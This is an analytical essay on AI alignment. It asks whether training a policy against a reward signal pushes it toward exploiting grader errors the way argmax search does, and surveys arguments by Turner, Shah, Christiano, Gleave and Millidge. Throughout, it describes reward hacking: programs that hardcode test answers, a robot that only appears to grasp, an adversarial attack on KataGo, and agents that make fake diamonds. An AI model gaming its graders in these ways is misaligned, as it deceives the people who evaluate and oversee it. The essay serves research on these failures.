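# Whether training a policy against a reward signal exerts the same adversarial pressure as argmax search

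## Graders, argmax search and policy-gradient training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers use it to make language models helpful in conversation, and according to a textbook chapter from Manning, it is the most commonly used training method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The scores come from a grader, which can be a person, a suite of software tests, a formula, or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human or other judgments).

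Graders make mistakes. People sometimes approve of a confident wrong answer, and a test suite will pass a program that only prints the answers the tests look for. An exploit, or adversarial input to the grader, is an output that the grader scores highly even though it fails at what the designers wanted. Some ways of using a grader find exploits much more readily than others. Adversarial pressure is the tendency of an optimization process to favour exploits over outputs that are actually good. The standard example of a process with strong adversarial pressure is argmax search, which uses the grader to score every available option and picks the one with the highest score.

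Argmax search over everything a language model could write is infeasible because there are far too many possible texts, so developers train the model on the grader's scores instead. The dispute is about whether that training exerts the same adversarial pressure.

### The optimizer's curse

Argmax search tends to select options whose scores are too high, even when the grader is unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten options are equally good, and the grader's score for each is its true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each option's score is right on average, but the highest of the ten scores is too high on average, because the option that comes first is the one with the largest error. The average overstatement is 1.54, according to the exact calculation in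 *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For larger sets, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides a good approximation, which gives an average overstatement of about 3.2 for 1,000 options and 4.9 for a million. Since the options are all equally good, searching more of them increases the overstatement without finding a better option.

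The example is a worst case in one respect. If some options really are better than others, a high score is partly evidence of quality, and the expected disappointment falls as the true values spread out. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a set of figures affected by a simulation error and showed that the disappointment falls more slowly than the original paper reported, though the general pattern held.

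The example is too mild in another respect. With normal noise, the largest error grows very slowly as the number of options increases. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations, and with ten billion options the largest error is roughly 6.4 standard deviations. If graders made only errors of this kind, argmax search would be disappointing but not much worse than that. People in AI safety worry about a different kind of error. A grader that reads long plans or programs may give a few inputs an enormous score for reasons unrelated to quality. If one option in a billion is like that, ten options drawn at random will include it about once in a hundred million tries, while argmax search over the full set will pick it every time.

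### One policy-gradient update

Training adjusts a policy, which is the trained system seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. A policy gradient method samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and makes the ones that scored above average more probable, without ever listing all the possible outputs.

In an invented example of one update, the prompt asks for a program and includes five tests, and the grader reports the fraction of the tests that the program passes. The policy writes four programs. Three are honest attempts that pass three tests, two tests and one test. The fourth has no working logic and just contains the five expected answers, so it passes every test. The scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.0, which average 0.55. Subtracting the average leaves +0.05, −0.15, −0.35 and +0.45. The training algorithm changes the network's weights slightly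 to make the programs with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely, each in proportion to its number. It then draws new samples from the changed policy and repeats the process, often for thousands of batches.

The basic version of this method is REINFORCE, and its update rule fits on a line:

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here θ denotes the network's weights, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives output y in response to prompt x. The last term, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. The grader's score is r, the baseline b is the average score here, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected direction of the update.

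Both sides of the dispute can point to this formula. Whether the program is any good appears nowhere in it; the only input about quality is r, which is why the program with the copied answers got the largest push in the example. But the update has terms only for outputs that the policy actually produced. An exploit that nobody sampled has no r, and so nothing reinforces it directly. There is also a difference in the quantity that each method maximizes. Policy-gradient training raises the average score of the policy's own outputs, whereas argmax search returns the single best-scoring option anywhere. (Whether many small updates end up at the argmax answer anyway is a mathematical matter with its own conditions.)

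Best-of-n sampling falls between argmax search and training. It draws n outputs from a policy and keeps the one the grader scores highest, without changing any weights. With n = 1 the grader has no influence, and as n grows the result approaches argmax search over the outputs the policy can produce. In a related method, rejection sampling, developers generate candidates, filter them by score and train on those that remain. Manning's *Rejection Sampling* ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods for fitting models to preferences.

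Training also commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, meaning the policy as it stood before training against the grader began. Developers keep a frozen copy of that policy and subtract from the score a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the copy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Under the definition in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a policy that always gives one particular output, which the starting policy gave one time in a thousand, has a KL divergence of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the starting policy gave it one time in a million, the figure is 13.8. The penalty is therefore larger for rarer exploits, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity, and a large enough grader error will outweigh it.

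Lambert notes in a lecture that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning. Limits on drift have since become popular again with large-scale tool use, but they now limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated the samples, rather than from the starting policy.

### Three places where optimization can happen

A lot of the argument over graders comes from people using "optimization" for different things, so it is worth being pedantic here.

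An agent can search when it acts, as a route planner does when it scores possible routes and picks the shortest, or as a language model does when wrapped in best-of-n sampling. The training process is also an optimizer, but it adjusts weights and finishes before the trained system is used. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls it the base optimizer, to distinguish it from a trained network that is itself an optimizer because it searches through possible plans according to some objective. What a trained agent aims at, if it aims at anything, is a separate question. An agent that plans skilfully might plan to get diamonds, or to get a high score from whoever counts them.

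Training and planning can each occur without the other. A spam filter is heavily trained but does no planning, while a route planner plans exhaustively and may never have been trained. So "the system exploited the grader" can mean different things. Under argmax search, the system selects the exploit when it acts because the exploit scores higher than the alternatives. Under policy-gradient training, the system learns a habit of producing the exploit because similar outputs scored well earlier, and the network need not contain any representation of the grader. This learned behaviour is reward hacking. An agent that aims at the score is a third case, since it has a reason to look for exploits that never came up in training.

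### How the question arose

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner and Garrett Baker criticized a design they saw behind many proposals for safe AI. In this design, an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. For example, designers who want diamonds build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will yield, then try to produce an actor whose only motivation is to find plans with high estimates. Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimizer.

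The essay makes the case with a parable about a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. In one version she gives the child a desire to work hard, and in the other a desire to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard. The two children behave alike when they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, it studies its model of the mother and looks for flaws in her judgment. It eventually discovers that some odd scribbles on a blackboard and a tilt of the head make the model return a rating of 10 million, where it usually returns 8 or 9. The child is still acting on the motivation it was given, which leads it to seek high evaluations.

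Turner and Baker concluded that a grader-optimizer's purpose leads it to look for exploits in the grader, whatever the grader is meant to measure, and that argmax search over all plans has the same problem because it causes the optimizer's curse at full strength. A smarter grader would not fix the design. Turner later estimated a probability of about 95% that nobody will train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

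Turner and Baker counted an agent as a grader-optimizer only if its goal is the high evaluation itself. They did not count someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that seems the most fun, even though that person is using an evaluation. They also stated outright that their argument concerned how a trained agent makes decisions, not the use of a grader in training. Their response to the suggestion that one might use a grader to train an actor to care about diamonds was roughly "sure". This exemption for training reflects Turner's view of reward as a chisel, which shapes a network's habits without becoming its goal.

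One commenter under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* described basic reinforcement from experience as "an unbounded adversarial search, but it's really slow", and thought the slowness might make it safe. Others asked how training would produce an agent that cares about diamonds, since trainers who mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the agent for them will teach it to value pictures. The agent would then inherit the grader's error without ever aiming for a high score. Defenders of the essay replied that this objection confuses how an agent thinks with how it came to think that way. The critics agreed that the two are distinct, but said that anyone choosing between designs has to worry about both.

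The defenders are right that a premise about what an agent wants does not establish what gradient updates do. But exempting training on those grounds only limits the argument's scope, and gives no reason to think that training is safe from the problem. Some researchers consider training one of the most worrying cases. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, a helper model is more likely to be exploited if it directly supplies the signal that the main system's training optimizes, and less likely if the optimization pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. A reward model supplies that signal directly, so it is among the more vulnerable helpers.

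The question of whether training has the same problem as argmax search combines three questions, which can have different answers.

One question is whether training pushes in the same direction as argmax search, favouring an exploit over an honest output in the cases where the search would. It clearly did in the example with the four programs. Whether it does in general depends on which outputs the policy samples and on how a weight change driven by one output affects the others.

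The commenter who called reinforcement slow agreed that it pushes towards exploits but disputed how strongly. Two methods can both favour exploits while one of them first gets a good deal of real improvement out of the grader. A KL penalty or a regularly corrected grader might keep training in that early period. The strength of the pressure is the part of the question that experiments can measure most directly, by optimizing one grader with several methods and checking the results against a better standard.

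Argmax search finds the scribbles on the blackboard because it evaluates every plan. In policy-gradient training, the grader can reward the scribbles only after the policy produces them, and a policy that starts out resembling ordinary human writing might never do so during an entire training run. Training could still reach them in at least two ways. First, outputs share weights, so rewarding a mild exploit can raise the probability of a more serious one that the policy hasn't sampled yet. After enough rounds, the policy may sample outputs that it had almost no chance of producing at the start. Second, training might produce a policy that reasons about its grader and could work out the scribbles for itself.

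## The view that training selects for whatever fools the grader

Turner and Baker exempted training from their warning because the warning rested on what an agent wants. Critics of the exemption leave the agent's wants out and argue from the update rule alone:

1. A policy-gradient update makes outputs that scored above average more probable, and outputs that scored below average less probable.
2. Exploits score highly, by definition.
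3. So when the policy produces an exploit, the update will usually make that exploit more probable.
4. The size of the push depends on the score and not on why the policy produced the output. A network with no representation of the grader gets the same push as one that is trying to fool it.
5. Therefore training favours exploits, whatever the trained agent itself wants.

If this view is right, making an agent indifferent to its score only moves the problem from the agent to the update rule. An agent that cares about diamonds has a reason to avoid being wrong about them, but the update rule passes any errors in the scores on to the agent.

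### Shah's selection argument

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave a more general version in 2022, in the comments under a follow-up essay by Turner. He argued that a useful AI system must produce very unusual plans. Most sequences of actions achieve nothing, so if a system reliably produces working software, some process must have selected its plans from a huge number of worse ones, however the system thinks. For any proposed design, one should therefore ask what that process selects for, and why it would select for good outcomes rather than something slightly different. In nearly every proposal that Shah thought had a chance, humans supply information about what is good, and that information influences which plans are selected. If some of the information is wrong, the process selects just as strongly for the wrong thing.

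Shah treated Turner's argument about the optimizer's curse as a special case of this. Shah accepted the argument but did not accept Turner's conclusion that people should avoid designs that search for the highest-rated plan, because Turner had not shown that the alternative escapes the general risk. In the parable, the mother gives her child a desire to work hard. A real trainer has to find a way to instil that desire, and might end up with a child who values doing challenging things, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

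One reply is that realistic agents do not search over all plans, but think of two or three and choose among those. Shah didn't think a short list made an agent safer in itself, because a capable agent's two or three plans are not random, and one has to ask how it came up with them. The agent might consider only plans much like those people have already tried. Shah thought this would help in the medium term, but people will eventually want new plans. The agent might instead draw on a safe subset of plans, but then somebody has to specify the subset. If the agent's values produced the list, one has to ask how it got those values. If nothing selected the plans strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

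A policy that outputs the first answer it generates does no search when it acts, but thousands of training batches may have gone into making that answer come first. This is the most useful part of Shah's argument for comparing training with argmax search.

### The picture of diamonds

In Shah's main example, a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds and rewards the agent for them. The reward strengthens whatever in the network led the agent to put a picture in front of its camera, so the agent comes to favour plans that produce pictures. It is not a grader-optimizer, because it does not aim for the trainer's approval and would keep making pictures if the trainer left.

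How easily this happens depends on how often each kind of attempt is rewarded and how often the agent tries it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt to make a real diamond succeeds one time in ten, that a picture fools the trainer nine times in ten, and that only 1% of the agent's early attempts use pictures. If each apparent success earns a reward of 1, the average reward is about 0.11. Picture attempts average 0.9, well above that baseline, and honest attempts average 0.1, slightly below it. Training therefore pushes the agent towards pictures and very slightly discourages making diamonds. The overall effect is small at first because the agent seldom tries pictures, and it grows as they become more common. If the agent never tries a picture, training doesn't push it towards them.

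Turner objected that an agent's values can be quite imperfect without disaster. For example, an agent that loses one of the many rules that steer it towards diamonds will still make diamonds. Shah answered that the worry was a rule that steers the agent towards pictures of diamonds, which is worse than a missing rule because the agent will use all of its abilities to follow it.

Shah also described an agent whose trainer reinforces thoughts like "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The thoughts do lead to diamonds, but the agent later fills the universe with clear quartz. Shah presented the two cases together, although they are different kinds of failure. In the quartz case, the trainer scored every diamond correctly, but the correct scores fitted more than one goal. No output fooled the grader, so this case does not show adversarial pressure. A designer should worry about both cases,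 but only the pictures support the claim that training selects for exploits.

### Whether the objection changes the subject

A commenter who leaned towards Turner's side thought that Shah was answering a different question, since the essay was about how an agent thinks, not how it came to think that way. The commenter added that training can go wrong under any design, and that people who try to build a grader-optimizer may also end up with the wrong grader or an actor that wants something else. If they succeed, their agent still looks for errors in its grader, which is an additional problem that an agent that cares directly about diamonds doesn't have.

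Using human judgments in training also doesn't make those judgments the agent's goal. The commenter gave the example of an agent that learned to do a backflip from human feedback, arguing that its weights encode a way of doing backflips and that nothing in them tracks the evaluator. That seems right, but training on human feedback has also produced an agent that appeared to grasp an object without actually grasping it. Neither agent needed to aim at the evaluators' approval. What the evaluators could see determined whether the agent learned the skill or only the appearance of it.

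Shah agreed about the scope of the essay but thought that a comparison of designs needs both halves. Shah also argued that the two supposedly separate problems have a common source. To instil the right values, trainers must judge the agent's plans accurately, or they will reward plans that came from the wrong values. But anyone who can judge plans that accurately already has a grader that is hard to fool, which is the extra thing a grader-optimizer needs. If Shah is right, it is misleading to count two problems for the grader-optimizer and only one for the other design.

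Shah acknowledges that this argument is very loose. An 80% solution to judging plans might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimizer might need better than 99%. This gap is a serious weakness in treating training and search alike. A grader used only in training has to cope only with the outputs the policy produces during training. The same grader could easily fail badly in a grader-optimizer, where it would have to withstand every plan the agent can think of, for as long as the agent runs and however clever it becomes.

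The exchange ended fairly close to agreement. The commenter still preferred direct values but granted that the better design wasn't obvious. The commenter also thought the deeper problem was understanding why a model makes its decisions, and Shah agreed to count that understanding as a way of judging plans accurately. The commenter reads Turner's essay better than Shah does. But Shah's examples are relevant to whether training exerts adversarial pressure, because that question is about where an agent's habits come from.

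### Whether selection arguments prove too much

Turner also objected to Shah's style of argument, writing that arguments from selection are vague and suggestive and prove too much, and that a more mechanistic analysis would be better. The objection has some merit, because "selection" covers processes as different as picking one finished plan and adjusting weights that many outputs share.

Shah asked Turner to name a way the arguments proved too much, since that would be concrete enough to settle. When Turner later insisted that the details of how an agent learns change the conclusions, Shah accepted that the details were real but still couldn't see which conclusion they changed. Shah also pointed out that Turner's comparison of the two designs left out the history of rewards that would produce each agent. Anyone who argues that one design is safer because its agent learned better values has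 to explain how the agent learned them.

Turner's general answer, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, was that robust grading is unnecessary as well as extremely hard, and that it is easy to tell plausible stories of successful training that do not depend on it. Such a story has to explain why occasional mistaken rewards do little damage, and the explanation depends on how rewards change the network.

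The four numbered premises prove too much if read as a forecast of how training will end. They hold equally for a policy that produces exploits in half of its samples and for one that would need a billion samples to produce its first, yet training could end very differently for the two. The premises are safer as a claim about which way an update pushes the policy once an exploit has appeared in a sample. Shah, too, claimed only that every design risks selecting for the wrong thing and that its supporters should explain why it won't.

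### Gradient descent as the adversary

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by Adam Gleave, applies the same reasoning to particular training methods. The risk that a main system exploits the helper that trains or checks it depends on its incentive and ability to do so. When the helper is a reward model, exploiting it is part of the training objective, and Gleave thinks this explains why reward hacking is so common. In practice, the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights in small steps), so the main system does not need to be clever or ill-intentioned.

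The argument assumes that helpers have errors to exploit, and Gleave had a good deal of evidence for this. As far as FAR AI knew in 2023, no machine learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games. Gleave estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve this vulnerability before AI transformed the world and a 35% chance that they never would.

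Gleave's ratings for five approaches to alignment are explicitly subjective:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult outputs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
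| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, which test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation learning trains a model to match a set of demonstrations, usually by people. Gleave considers it safer because the optimization only pushes the model towards the demonstrations and doesn't reward outputs for impressing a judge. The nearest equivalent of reward hacking is overfitting, where the model copies the particular examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. The model could still develop objectives of its own during training. The main drawback is that performance stops at about the human level.

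Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit. It starts with an imitation-trained model, which can then question copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, so the optimization steers away from exploits. But the model is also well placed to identify its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the tree of questions.

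Auditing tools supply no training signal, but if developers abandon a run or change its settings whenever a tool reports a problem, they will tend to keep systems whose problems the tool misses. Gleave compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set. This illustrates premise 4, because the pressure comes entirely from the developers' choices and the system needs no information about the tool.

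Reinforcement learning and imitation learning get the same rating for ability, and the whole difference in risk between them comes from the incentive column, which records whether the objective rewards exploits. That rating covers the direction of training pressure, but not its strength or whether training ever reaches the exploits.

### What the premises establish

The first premise is just the update rule, and the second is true by definition. But training favours exploits over honest work only if the exploits score higher, and often they can't. Suppose a policy writes two correct programs, one that only prints the expected answers, and one that fails every test. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75, so each of the three passing programs gets a push of +0.25. The update favours passing over failing, but it does not favour the fake over the honest programs. Argmax search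 would not favour the fake either, because the three passing programs tie for the highest score.

When a grader has a maximum score, exploits outscore honest answers mainly on tasks that the policy cannot yet do honestly. In the earlier example, no honest program passed more than three of the five tests. A learned reward model often has no fixed maximum, so an exploit can outscore even the best honest answer. If the policy produces such an exploit, the argument holds, and training pushes toward the exploit as argmax search does, whatever the agent's motives.

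The argument assumes that training puts strong pressure on a policy to fool the grader. Shah's phrase "strongly selected" doesn't establish this, because strong selection by a mostly accurate grader mostly favors good work, at least for a while. A policy that goes from solving 30% of its problems to solving 90% has been heavily selected, nearly always for the right thing. How long that lasts depends on how large the grader's errors are, how soon the policy finds them, and, as one of Gleave's critics pointed out, whether anyone corrects the grader along the way.

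The argument also assumes that training reaches the exploits, because premise 3 applies only once the policy has produced one. Gleave's best evidence for this is the attack on KataGo, in which training led the adversary to a winning exploit even though it started as a randomly initialized network. However, the adversary's only task was to beat KataGo, and learning to play honestly at a superhuman level would probably have taken far more training than the exploit did. A language model starts with habits learned from human text, and on most tasks it can raise its score for some time by doing better work. An exploit is therefore less necessary for it than for the Go adversary, and it may be much less likely to find one by chance.

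## The view that training only reshapes what the policy already does

Policy-gradient training can't directly reinforce an exploit that the policy never produces, and Shah's selection argument doesn't show that the policy will produce it. Alex Turner and others who think of training as a series of small changes to a network begin with this point. They accept that an update makes a high-scoring exploit more probable, but deny that training searches for exploits as argmax search does. They argue that each update only adjusts what the network computed in the situations it encountered.

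### Reward as a chisel

Turner set out this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks the word "reward" misleads people, who often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to want reward, and he suggests "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Just before the press, the robot's network was processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens computations about those things. The button played no part in the robot's decision, and the update gives the robot no reason to want it pressed.

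Turner compares a reward function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. Those treats would be wrong as a definition of the goal, but they work as training. Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that a reward function with errors can likewise produce an agent with good habits.

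In one of Turner's examples, a trainer behind one-way glass watches an agent solve mazes and rewards it for touching a gold coin at the end. The agent could fool this trainer by covering the glass with a screen that shows it touching gold coins. Turner doesn't mind that such an exploit exists, as long as training has given the agent a habit of going for gold coins and not an interest in the trainer's ratings. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, endorsed a dialogue in which his side calls this technically correct but says that trainers should worry about such exploits anyway. The dialogue cites the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object. But that robot probably came across its exploit in ordinary practice, since a hand reaching for an object will sometimes end up between the object and the camera, whereas an agent would not build a deceptive screen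 by accident.

The chisel view allows for trained systems that cheat, though it is easily mistaken for a prediction that they won't. After language models had learned to cheat on programming tests, Turner drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions had failed. Turner then dropped the concession, reasoning in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that the essay had never been about gaming a specification. Commenting elsewhere as TurnTrout, Turner described a model that cheats this way as optimizing for things like passing the tests, not for reward. One commenter on the 2025 post doubted that this distinction was natural.

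Where that line falls hardly matters for adversarial pressure, because a model that prints the expected answers has learned an exploit whatever its goals are. So the chisel view can't show that training is safe from exploits in general, though it might still explain which exploits a model will learn in training.

### Limit results and finite training

Turner contrasts two descriptions of training. People who see training as optimizing a network for reward predict the result by asking which policy would score highest. People who see it as a sequence of updates, each computed from data the policy actually encountered, have to follow those updates to predict the result. Shah compares the first description to Newtonian mechanics and the second to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use.

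Turner illustrates the difference with a network learning to play Pac-Man. It runs into ghosts and dots, gets negative and positive rewards, and gradually learns to predict which moves lead to each. The network never has access to the reward function. Between updates, a programmer could overwrite the code that computes rewards and then restore it, and the network would turn out the same. Only the rewards it received, and what it was computing at the time, can affect the result.

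Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach the best-scoring policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how much reward can follow from each state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carries an enormous reward, its value spreads back through the table until the agent sets off to get it. But the guarantee holds only if the algorithm covers every state and action, and Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. He concludes that such theorems don't apply to real training "even in spirit", and warns against applying results that hold in the limit of infinite training to training that stops.

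Another difficulty with the infinite-data limit is that the policy helps choose its own data. A person who likes candy and has sworn off dentists will never collect rewards from dental visits, however long they keep learning. It isn't clear what "infinite data" would mean for such a learner.

The warning is sound, but it only removes one argument for expecting exploits, since showing that a theorem doesn't apply is not evidence that its conclusion is false. Developers also work hard to make real training behave more like the ideal. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) points out that the people who design these methods themselves select for high reward, and have a strong incentive to replace a method that leaves a policy stuck with low-scoring habits. One participant in the post's discussion thought this extra selection was probably too weak to produce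 policies that care about reward. It could still let training find more exploits, whatever the policies care about.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, objected in the comments under Turner's 2022 essay. In his view, a policy that works out which actions will bring reward, and takes them, will tend to outscore one that just tries to do the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to find such policies over time. Turner had doubted that training would strengthen thoughts about reward in an agent that had none to begin with. Christiano replied that if gradient descent can't introduce a new kind of thinking, it is hard to see how GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word, got beyond statistical associations between words to their meanings.

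The first version of Turner's essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner corrected this as untrue in general. Gradient descent also builds new computations, as when it turns a network of random numbers into an image classifier. The claim that training only reshapes existing behaviour is therefore roughly right for a single update but misleading for thousands of updates.

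But Turner also saw a difference between GPT-3's training and policy-gradient training. GPT-3's data supplied the correct next word every time, so each update pushed the model towards that word even when the model had given it almost no probability. Policy-gradient training scores only what the policy sampled. Turner added that an agent can't learn a maze without telling exits from walls, so training has to build that distinction, but the agent can learn the maze without representing the memory location that stores its reward.

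Two failures could keep a policy from learning an exploit, and the exchange sometimes conflates them. In a failure to explore, the policy never produces the exploit, so the training algorithm never receives a score for it. In a failure to optimize, the policy produces some higher-scoring behaviour, but the updates don't make it produce that behaviour reliably. The gain may be too small to distinguish from noise, or every small change toward the behaviour may lower the score before raising it. More varied sampling would fix a failure to explore, while a failure to optimize requires more data or a better algorithm.

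Christiano didn't think exploration was the obstacle, because the policy doesn't have to discover anything unusual. Unless trainers take extraordinary care, the grader's scores will differ slightly from the quality of the work even in ordinary outputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that people rating answers out of ten give confident answers 6.3 on average and equally good but more hesitant ones 6.0. If half of the policy's answers are confident, the baseline is 6.15. Confident answers then score 0.15 above the baseline on average and hesitant ones 0.15 below, so training tends to make the policy more confident. Nearly every batch contains both kinds, and taking more samples averages out the noise.

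Turner replied that the essay's claim was mostly about exploration, and agreed that an agent forced to try seizing its own reward signal would learn to do it. But an agent might avoid exploring on purpose. In his example, an agent that has learned to like raspberries finds out about a blueberry worth a hundred times the reward. It may avoid the blueberry if it foresees that eating it would change its tastes. One critic replied that an agent able to foresee that change could also foresee the reward, and offered to bet that EfficientZero, an existing system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would eat the blueberry.

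I think Christiano is right about grader errors that ordinary outputs run into, and the chisel view gives no reason to expect training to avoid them. His objection is much weaker for exploits far from anything the policy does, because there are no samples of them to score. It also doesn't show that a policy will learn to reason about its grader (a later section discusses this), since sounding confident is a simpler habit that earns the same 0.3 points. Another commenter noted that a training method can favour simpler policies even when they earn slightly less.

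The starting policy also matters. Turner wrote in 2025 that the original essay had overlooked that language models learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward, which training could reinforce. Exploration is a much weaker defence against cheating for a model that has read about it than for a robot that starts with random weights.

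### Diamonds and Liemonds

A trained agent may also search when it acts, and it might then find exploits that never came up in training. In February 2023 a member of an AI safety forum asked why safe AI systems should need to withstand an adversary when nobody is attacking them. One reply was that the agent's own planner is the adversary. The reply described an agent with a network that proposes actions, a model that predicts their consequences, and a value function (a network that estimates how good each outcome is). The agent tries many sequences of actions in its model and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the value function overrates some bizarre outcome, the planner will tend to find it.

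The long exchange that followed was mainly about Liemonds, hypothetical fakes that the value function scores as diamonds. They take far fewer resources to make, so an agent could score many times higher by producing them than it ever could with real diamonds.

The critic thought that any capable planner would come up with the idea. People who care about saving lives have thought of uploading minds into computers, although nothing in their experience of saving lives involved it. Training might teach the planner to avoid particular fakes, but a new environment would offer new ones. The critic compared this to removing all but five of a thousand needles from a haystack when the searcher is very good at finding needles.

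The defender, who offered Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) as a model of how training might go, argued that the agent uses its planner to find ways to get diamonds, not ways to maximize the value function's output. Making Liemonds takes different steps from making diamonds, so an agent that studies geology or visits jewellers won't produce them by accident. It will mostly come across real diamonds, which will reinforce the habits that led to them. Turner had argued more generally in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) that an agent's values direct its search and are not what it searches against.

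They also disagreed about tricks that the agent discovers during training. The critic imagined an agent that finds an error in its value function every hundred steps or so, with human corrections fixing each error about fifty steps later. While an error lasts, it strengthens the agent's habit of trying odd tricks, and the correction changes the value function but not the habit. The defender expected the habit to fade because it would get no stronger on balance, while the habits that produce diamonds would keep getting stronger.

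One of the defender's comparisons applies directly to best-of-n sampling. Searching all possible images for the one that a face classifier scores highest will probably turn up something that isn't a face. The defender bet that if one instead drew 10,000 images from a generator trained on natural pictures and kept the five with the highest scores, all five would be faces. The critic accepted that a search this limited might be safe. Picking the best of 10,000 images applies about 13 bits of selection (10,000 ≈ 2^13.3), so the method works as long as the generator needs more selection than that to produce an image that fools the classifier. Both also agreed that an agent weighing every possible future by its score needs a value function without exploitable errors.

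The critic's best example was a value function that overrates blue diamonds. During training, the agent gets larger updates for finding blue diamonds and comes to prefer them. Later it finds a bucket of blue paint and starts painting diamonds. Training never included a painted diamond or reinforced painting, but the agent finds the exploit by generalizing from an error that training did reinforce. I find this more persuasive than the Liemonds, because the defender's case depends on the fakes leaving no trace in the training data, and graders' mistakes often do leave traces. Another participant in these debates pointed out that labelling errors tend to be systematic, and that a network can learn a systematic error more easily than the concept the trainers intended.

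The critic was less worried about plain policy-gradient training than about methods in which a learned value function guides every update. Those updates carry much information about the value function's weaknesses, whereas plain policy-gradient training gives the policy only the scores of its own outputs. The critic gave this difference little weight in 2023, believing that no system trained purely with policy gradients had done anything impressive. Developers have since trained capable reasoning models with policy-gradient methods, so the difference now matters much more.

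### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed terms for the difference between these agents in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer searches afresh for the best answer each time it meets a situation. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to answers during training and afterwards just applies it. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y in situation x, the two produce their answers like this:

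Direct: y = argmax over all y of r(x, y)

Amortized: y = fφ(x), where φ stands for weights fixed in training

The word "amortized" comes from spreading a cost over time. Training takes a lot of compute, after which each answer takes little. One commenter pointed out that developers can use the same reward model directly, through best-of-n sampling, or in amortized form, by training a policy against it.

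Millidge expects search and amortized policies to differ in safety. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power to play arbitrarily well, and with more power it may do things it has never done before. An amortized player must be trained on millions of games, and its behaviour in new positions depends on how well its network generalizes. Extra computing power mostly makes it a more accurate model of its training data. If those data make harmful answers very unlikely, a better model should be safer. Millidge notes that asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 would produce, at best, what people writing today imagine such a book would contain.

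Real systems often combine a learned policy with search. AlphaGo uses its policy to suggest moves and then searches among them. People act mostly on habit but can plan when a problem is new and important. Millidge thought the first human-level AI systems would probably be hybrids that rely mainly on amortized optimization.

The idea of amortized optimization makes the chisel view more precise. Policy-gradient training produces an amortized optimizer, so the policy doesn't search for the highest-scoring answer each time it responds. But Millidge's safety argument is strongest when the training data are fixed, as they are for a model that imitates human text. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, and the grader's scores determine which parts count as successes. An exploit that scores well therefore becomes one of the solutions the policy learns to reproduce.

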